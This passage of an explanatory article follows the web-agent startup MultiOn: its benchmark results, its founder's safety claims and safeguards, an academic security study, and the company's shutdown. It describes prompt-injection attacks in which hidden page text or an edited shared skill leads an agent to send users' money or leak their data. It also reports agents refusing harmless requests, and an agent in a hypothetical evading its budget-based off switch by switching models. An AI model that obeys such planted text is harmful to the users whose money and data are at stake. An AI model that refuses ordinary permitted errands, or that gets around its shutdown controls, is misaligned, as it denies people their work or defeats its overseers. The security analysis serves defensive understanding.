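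Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks. The open models Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 followed with 26.1% and 24.2%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. The top score on travel tasks was 30.8%. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any model. Human reviewers who graded Claude's attempts gave it 34.6%, so the automated grading doesn't seem to have been too strict.

Some of these failures had little to do with understanding the page. Websites blocked agents as bots, and agents sometimes refused harmless requests on safety grounds. Many filled in everything but stopped before pressing the last button. GPT-5.4 often quit early, after an average of 13 browser actions, so its score partly reflects how it worked with the test software. Garg's instruction to "never give up" would have been little help to Claude. Its failed runs had a median of 120 actions, against 64 for its successes, because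 it kept retrying things that didn't work.

Cost also remained a problem. Claude's attempts averaged $7.51 each, or more than $22 for every task completed. GLM-5 cost $0.64 an attempt and under $3 per completed task.

Agents do better when they don't face a live website's defences. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates one fictional user's computer, with 17 web apps already logged in and years of emails, orders and bank transactions. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of 184 personal-assistant tasks, but only 36% of those that involved seven or more apps. In early 2024, Garg had also found it difficult to carry information from one site to another.

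Some published scores are much higher. Steel.dev, which runs a tracker of agent benchmarks, lists 97.0% for Browser Use Cloud on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Zhang and colleagues class those tasks as read-only, meaning the agent mostly has to find something and doesn't have to submit an order or a form. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* cautions that human and automated reviewers can give quite different scores. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard would be a useful outside check, but its maintainers have paused adding new models while they work on measuring reliability.

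Developers have released stronger models since Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in the spring, so 33.3% probably understates what the best agents could do by December 2026. It is still a much better measure of how hard ordinary errands were for a general-purpose agent than 95.4% on OpenTable. The models that scored 33.3% were almost two years newer than the Llama 3 model in MultiOn's experiment.

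## Safety promises, the security test and the end of the product

MultiOn's agent worked in users' own accounts, so unlike the agents in ClawBench, it could spend their money. Garg released it while admitting that it was unpredictable, and he defended that decision.

### Wrong burgers and self-driving cars

In July 2023, Labenz asked Garg on The Cognitive Revolution how safe a web agent had to be before release, and brought up self-driving cars. Garg answered that a car can kill someone, so it has to be right about 99.999% of the time. A consumer's web agent, he said, might send the wrong message or buy slightly the wrong thing, but the user can apologise or return the order. He therefore thought it was fine to release an agent in low-risk settings and improve it as people used it. He thought the risks were higher in businesses, so MultiOn wasn't starting there.

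This is right for many errands. If the agent puts the wrong pasta in an Instacart basket, the user loses a minute, and the company learns something it might not have found in its own tests. But some consumer errands are much harder to undo. Labenz had just given Garg the example of a stranger editing one of MultiOn's shared skills so that the agent sends them the user's money through the payment app Venmo. Leaked data can be worse, because a home address or the contents of an inbox can't be made secret again or replaced like a bank card.

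Rare accidents also add up. Suppose 10,000 people, roughly the size of MultiOn's beta in early 2024, each give the agent one errand a week. If one errand in 10,000 causes a loss that the user can't reverse, that makes about 52 such losses a year. This estimate covers only accidents. An attacker who finds a way to trick the agent can reuse it on every user, so a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that the agent is safe from attack.

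Garg's view had changed by December 2024. He told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that much of what agents do involves "hard" decisions, those that are costly and irreversible. MultiOn had spent a good amount of time on detecting them. A small model could handle reversible actions, but irreversible ones needed a lot of checking first. This rule is better than the one from 2023 because it depends on the action, not on whether the customer is a person or a business. It's still difficult to apply, since the agent has to recognise an irreversible step before taking it, and a button marked "continue" may place the order.

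MultiOn also moved away from consumers. In Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc*, Garg said in early 2025 that the company's previous year had been "very much about developer APIs", along with a lot of enterprise work, the setting he had earlier called riskier.

### What MultiOn built and what it planned

On its website, MultiOn called privacy, security, safety and alignment "pillars of our approach". Garg described the safeguards in his first two interviews with Labenz, presenting some as working and others only as things the company could do.

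| Safeguard | Status, according to Garg |
|---|---|
| Closed beta | In place in July 2023 |
| Blocked banking and other risky websites | In place in July 2023 |
| Check on each command before it ran | In place in July 2023 |
| Detection of prompt injection | Built by January 2024 |
| Controls to change or stop the agent's behaviour on a given site | Built by January 2024 |
| User's confirmation before a purchase | An option in July 2023 |
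| Skills that strangers couldn't edit | An idea in July 2023 |

Garg said MultiOn could have opened the extension to everyone through the Chrome Web Store but kept the user base small while it looked for malicious uses. He worried that a mistake by such a general agent could set off a "very massive chain reaction" before the company could stop it. That worry is in some tension with his view that most mistakes were easy to reverse. The beta became more open over time. In January 2024, Labenz told listeners that Garg was offering immediate access to anyone willing to try the tweeting prompt.

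The check on each command relied on MultiOn's small command language. Garg said the check could rule out malicious actions, privacy violations and hacking attempts. That claim is too strong, because software can easily confirm that a command is valid, but typing a card number into a box is the same command on a real shop's website and on a fraudulent one. Telling them apart requires judging whether the user would want the agent to do it. Garg described such a step on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2024 and suggested that another call to GPT-4 could make the judgment.

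He was more worried about prompt injection, where text on a web page tricks the agent into treating it as an instruction. His example was a page with a hidden message telling the agent to send the attacker cryptocurrency. In January 2024 he said that MultiOn had built classifiers to catch any injection and hadn't yet seen a real attack. If so, the classifiers had not been tried against a real attack, and he gave no figures from tests.

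Labenz was sceptical of such defences. Garg had recommended that other developers use OpenAI's moderation service and add a line to the prompt telling the model not to do harmful things. Labenz replied that when he last checked, the service hadn't flagged a blatant phishing prompt he had written. He also mentioned a contest in which thousands of people tried to trick language models, and usually got past such instructions with a little clever wording. Garg agreed that generic attacks were easy to avoid but that sophisticated attacks on a particular system were a harder problem.

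In the same conversation, Garg conceded that MultiOn hadn't built many guardrails yet "because we wanted to make it work first". He added that the company had the systems it needed to add them and could correct the agent's behaviour almost at once if someone found a problem. Quick repairs are valuable, but they do little for the first user whose money has already gone to a stranger.

Startups often work in this order, and an agent that can't finish an errand does limited damage. But MultiOn's agent could already check out on shopping sites and post from people's accounts, so it worked well enough to need the guardrails. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Garg's claim a few minutes earlier that MultiOn was taking precautions he didn't think anyone else had. Perhaps both were true, since few agent developers were doing much about prompt injection at the time.

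### Private data

The extension's profile was another risk. Garg told Labenz in 2023 that users could store credit cards and passwords in it, and he guaranteed that everything would stay on the user's machine. But the planner was GPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so any detail the planner had to read would have left the machine unless MultiOn substituted a placeholder.

Labenz raised a related problem in January 2024. The company wanted to train its models on recordings of the agent at work, and the agent was working inside people's email. Garg said MultiOn wouldn't train directly on users' logged-in accounts and would rely mostly on public data and on testers, some of them paid. The company had recorded millions of runs by the end of the year, but he didn't say how many came from testers and how many from ordinary users.

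### Off switches and Skynet

Discussing more powerful agents with Labenz in July 2023, Garg said that every agent needs an off switch, and that the existing one was the API, because an agent that has used up its OpenAI budget can't do anything. That's true of an agent that depends on one paid model, but a spending limit is a poor off switch because the agent can do a lot of harm before the money runs out. Garg suggested adding explicit controls that cut the agent off from its language model, and perhaps safety mechanisms in the hardware.

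Garg thought an agent should never be able to modify its own source code. If it could, it might find someone's key for Claude, Anthropic's model, on the internet and switch to Claude when GPT-4 stopped working. The rule would therefore help protect the off switch, but it wouldn't cover further training, which changes a model's behaviour without changing the agent's source code. Garg was interested in training agents directly on the live internet, though in January 2024 he said MultiOn would want to avoid harm by choosing reversible tasks, such as research, or by stopping the agent before the final step of an order.

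Garg showed an early version to a Stanford professor, who told him he had invented Skynet, the AI that turns against humanity in the Terminator films. Garg half agreed, but said the underlying models weren't there yet. Labenz had reached a similar conclusion after testing GPT-4 before its release. He considered it safe to release because its power was limited, not because anyone had it under control. That reasoning was reasonable in 2023, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

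### The security study

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Maryland later tested whether an outsider could make commercial agents act against their users through content the agents came across while working. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. The attacks required no knowledge of machine learning. Several succeeded against MultiOn in early trials, and the team called MultiOn "a powerful system but also extremely vulnerable".

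The researchers never measured how vulnerable MultiOn was, because the company had disabled the product after organisational changes by the time they began recording success rates. The counts they reported for stealing private data must therefore come from the other web agent in the study, Anthropic's Computer Use, which gave the data away in all ten trials of one version of the attack and in none of the ten trials of another. A few successes against MultiOn are good evidence that attackers could exploit it, but they don't show how often an attack would have worked, because results depend so heavily on the set-up.

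The study also shows why several of Garg's safeguards would have been little help. Blocking banking websites doesn't stop harmful text on an ordinary page, and requiring confirmation before a purchase doesn't stop an attacker who wants information. Li and colleagues pointed out that MultiOn's agent might keep a credit card number in its long-term memory well after the user had finished shopping, and that users couldn't see the memory's contents. The classifiers that Garg had described in January 2024 either missed these attacks or weren't running in the version that the researchers tried.

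Garg didn't mention the study in his early 2025 interview with Cerebral Valley, but he discussed the problem. He described a website that instructs an agent to send money and said, "I've actually seen this happen before at MultiOn". A year earlier he had said the company hadn't seen any real attacks, so this one probably happened during 2024, unless he meant an internal test. He now wanted guardrails around payments and secure access, possibly including audits, proof that the user had authorised the action, and two-factor authentication.

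### The end of MultiOn's agent

MultiOn's end-of-year post didn't give a date for the shutdown. The product probably ended between the day before Thanksgiving in 2024, when Labenz was still trying a prototype, and February 2025, when Li and colleagues reported that it had been disabled. They attributed the shutdown to the organisational changes, not to security.

In the post, which he signed as chief executive, Shaya wrote that Garg had decided to leave "to explore new things" and that the market for agents had become crowded. He said MultiOn would become a purely consumer company and take a new name within two months. Its recent hires included a consumer strategist who had advised YouTube and Airbnb, a marketing executive and a product designer from Pinterest, as well as an AI researcher from Microsoft. Shaya didn't say in the post that the company was switching off its agent, or explain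 what would happen to developers who used the API.

According to YesPress' *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"*, an unsigned and very flattering profile, Shaya announced the new name, Please, in January 2025, partly because people kept pronouncing MultiOn as "MUL-chun". The company had raised $20 million in May 2024 at a valuation of $100 million. Its iPhone app followed in February 2026. The app stores ideas and uses AI to turn them into plans. Customers can hand the details to human assistants called Please Pros, who book restaurants, as MultiOn had trained Agent Q to do, and make phone calls.

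Shaya's side of the business still owns the old name. TrademarkDir's *MULTION Trademark*, a copy of the US record, lists MultiOn, Inc as the owner. The company applied in July 2024 and received the registration in November 2025, months after it had stopped using the name for its product. The registration doesn't mean the agent was still running.

### AGI, Inc.

Garg's next company, AGI, Inc., is a different company from MultiOn, though a similar name had been linked to MultiOn earlier. In July 2023, Labenz introduced Garg as the founder of "the AGI company Inc, also known as MultiOn". Garg said he had checked whether the name was available and was surprised that it was. He said the company wasn't actively using it but might later, perhaps for a nonprofit.

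In early 2025 Garg told Cerebral Valley much the same story about AGI, Inc., whose name had been "incredibly available", and said someone had offered him $10 million for it. AGI, Inc. also calls itself The AGI Company, so he seems to have revived a name he had registered for MultiOn. He didn't say in either interview whether he had kept the original corporation or set up a new one. The company behind the agent was calling itself MultiOn, Inc. by July 2024, when it applied for the trademark.

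Garg described AGI, Inc. as a spin-out and said some of MultiOn's founding members had joined him, while Shaya's post mentioned only a departure. The simplest reading is that the founders separated, Shaya kept the company and its brand, and Garg took some of the team and continued to work on agents.

Garg presented the new company as a research lab that would make agents trustworthy, and dismissed OpenAI's agent, Operator, as "more of a toy". He said the most expensive part was getting from 95% reliability to 99%, and that each further decimal place was much harder again. In *Everyday AGI*, he later set the goal of making artificial general intelligence "safe, reliable, and universally accessible".

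### Agents on phones

By 2026 Garg was promoting agents that operate a phone's apps. In Entrepreneur's *I Turned Down a Near Million Dollar Job Offer From OpenAI*, he said he wanted to build something like an advanced Siri, also his ambition for MultiOn. AGI, Inc. had raised $8 million in June 2025 and was raising more. About 500,000 people had joined the app's waiting list in three months. AGI, Inc.'s *Media Features* lists a January 2026 TechCrunch article about its Android app and March 2026 coverage of a partnership with the chipmaker Qualcomm.

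In Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations*, Garg emphasised privacy. AGI, Inc. was adapting models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to run on Qualcomm's chips, whereas the Agent Q model had 70 billion. The company was also working with Lenovo on the manufacturer's Qira agent. A model on the phone doesn't have to send everything it reads to a server, which addresses one of the weaknesses of the 2023 extension. The privacy benefit is only partial because the design also does some of the work in the cloud.

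Running a model locally doesn't stop prompt injection. A malicious message can mislead a model on a phone just as it can mislead one on a server, and the phone may hold the user's texts, photos and banking apps. Garg's off switch from 2023 depended on an OpenAI budget, so it wouldn't work on a local model.

AGI, Inc.'s *Meet AGI-0* reports that the company's agent scored 97.4% on AndroidWorld, a test of tasks in 20 Android apps, against 74.14% for the next agent on its chart. AndroidWorld measures whether an agent finishes its tasks, not whether it can resist an attack. The company also advertises an API for purchases and checkouts, with "secure payments".
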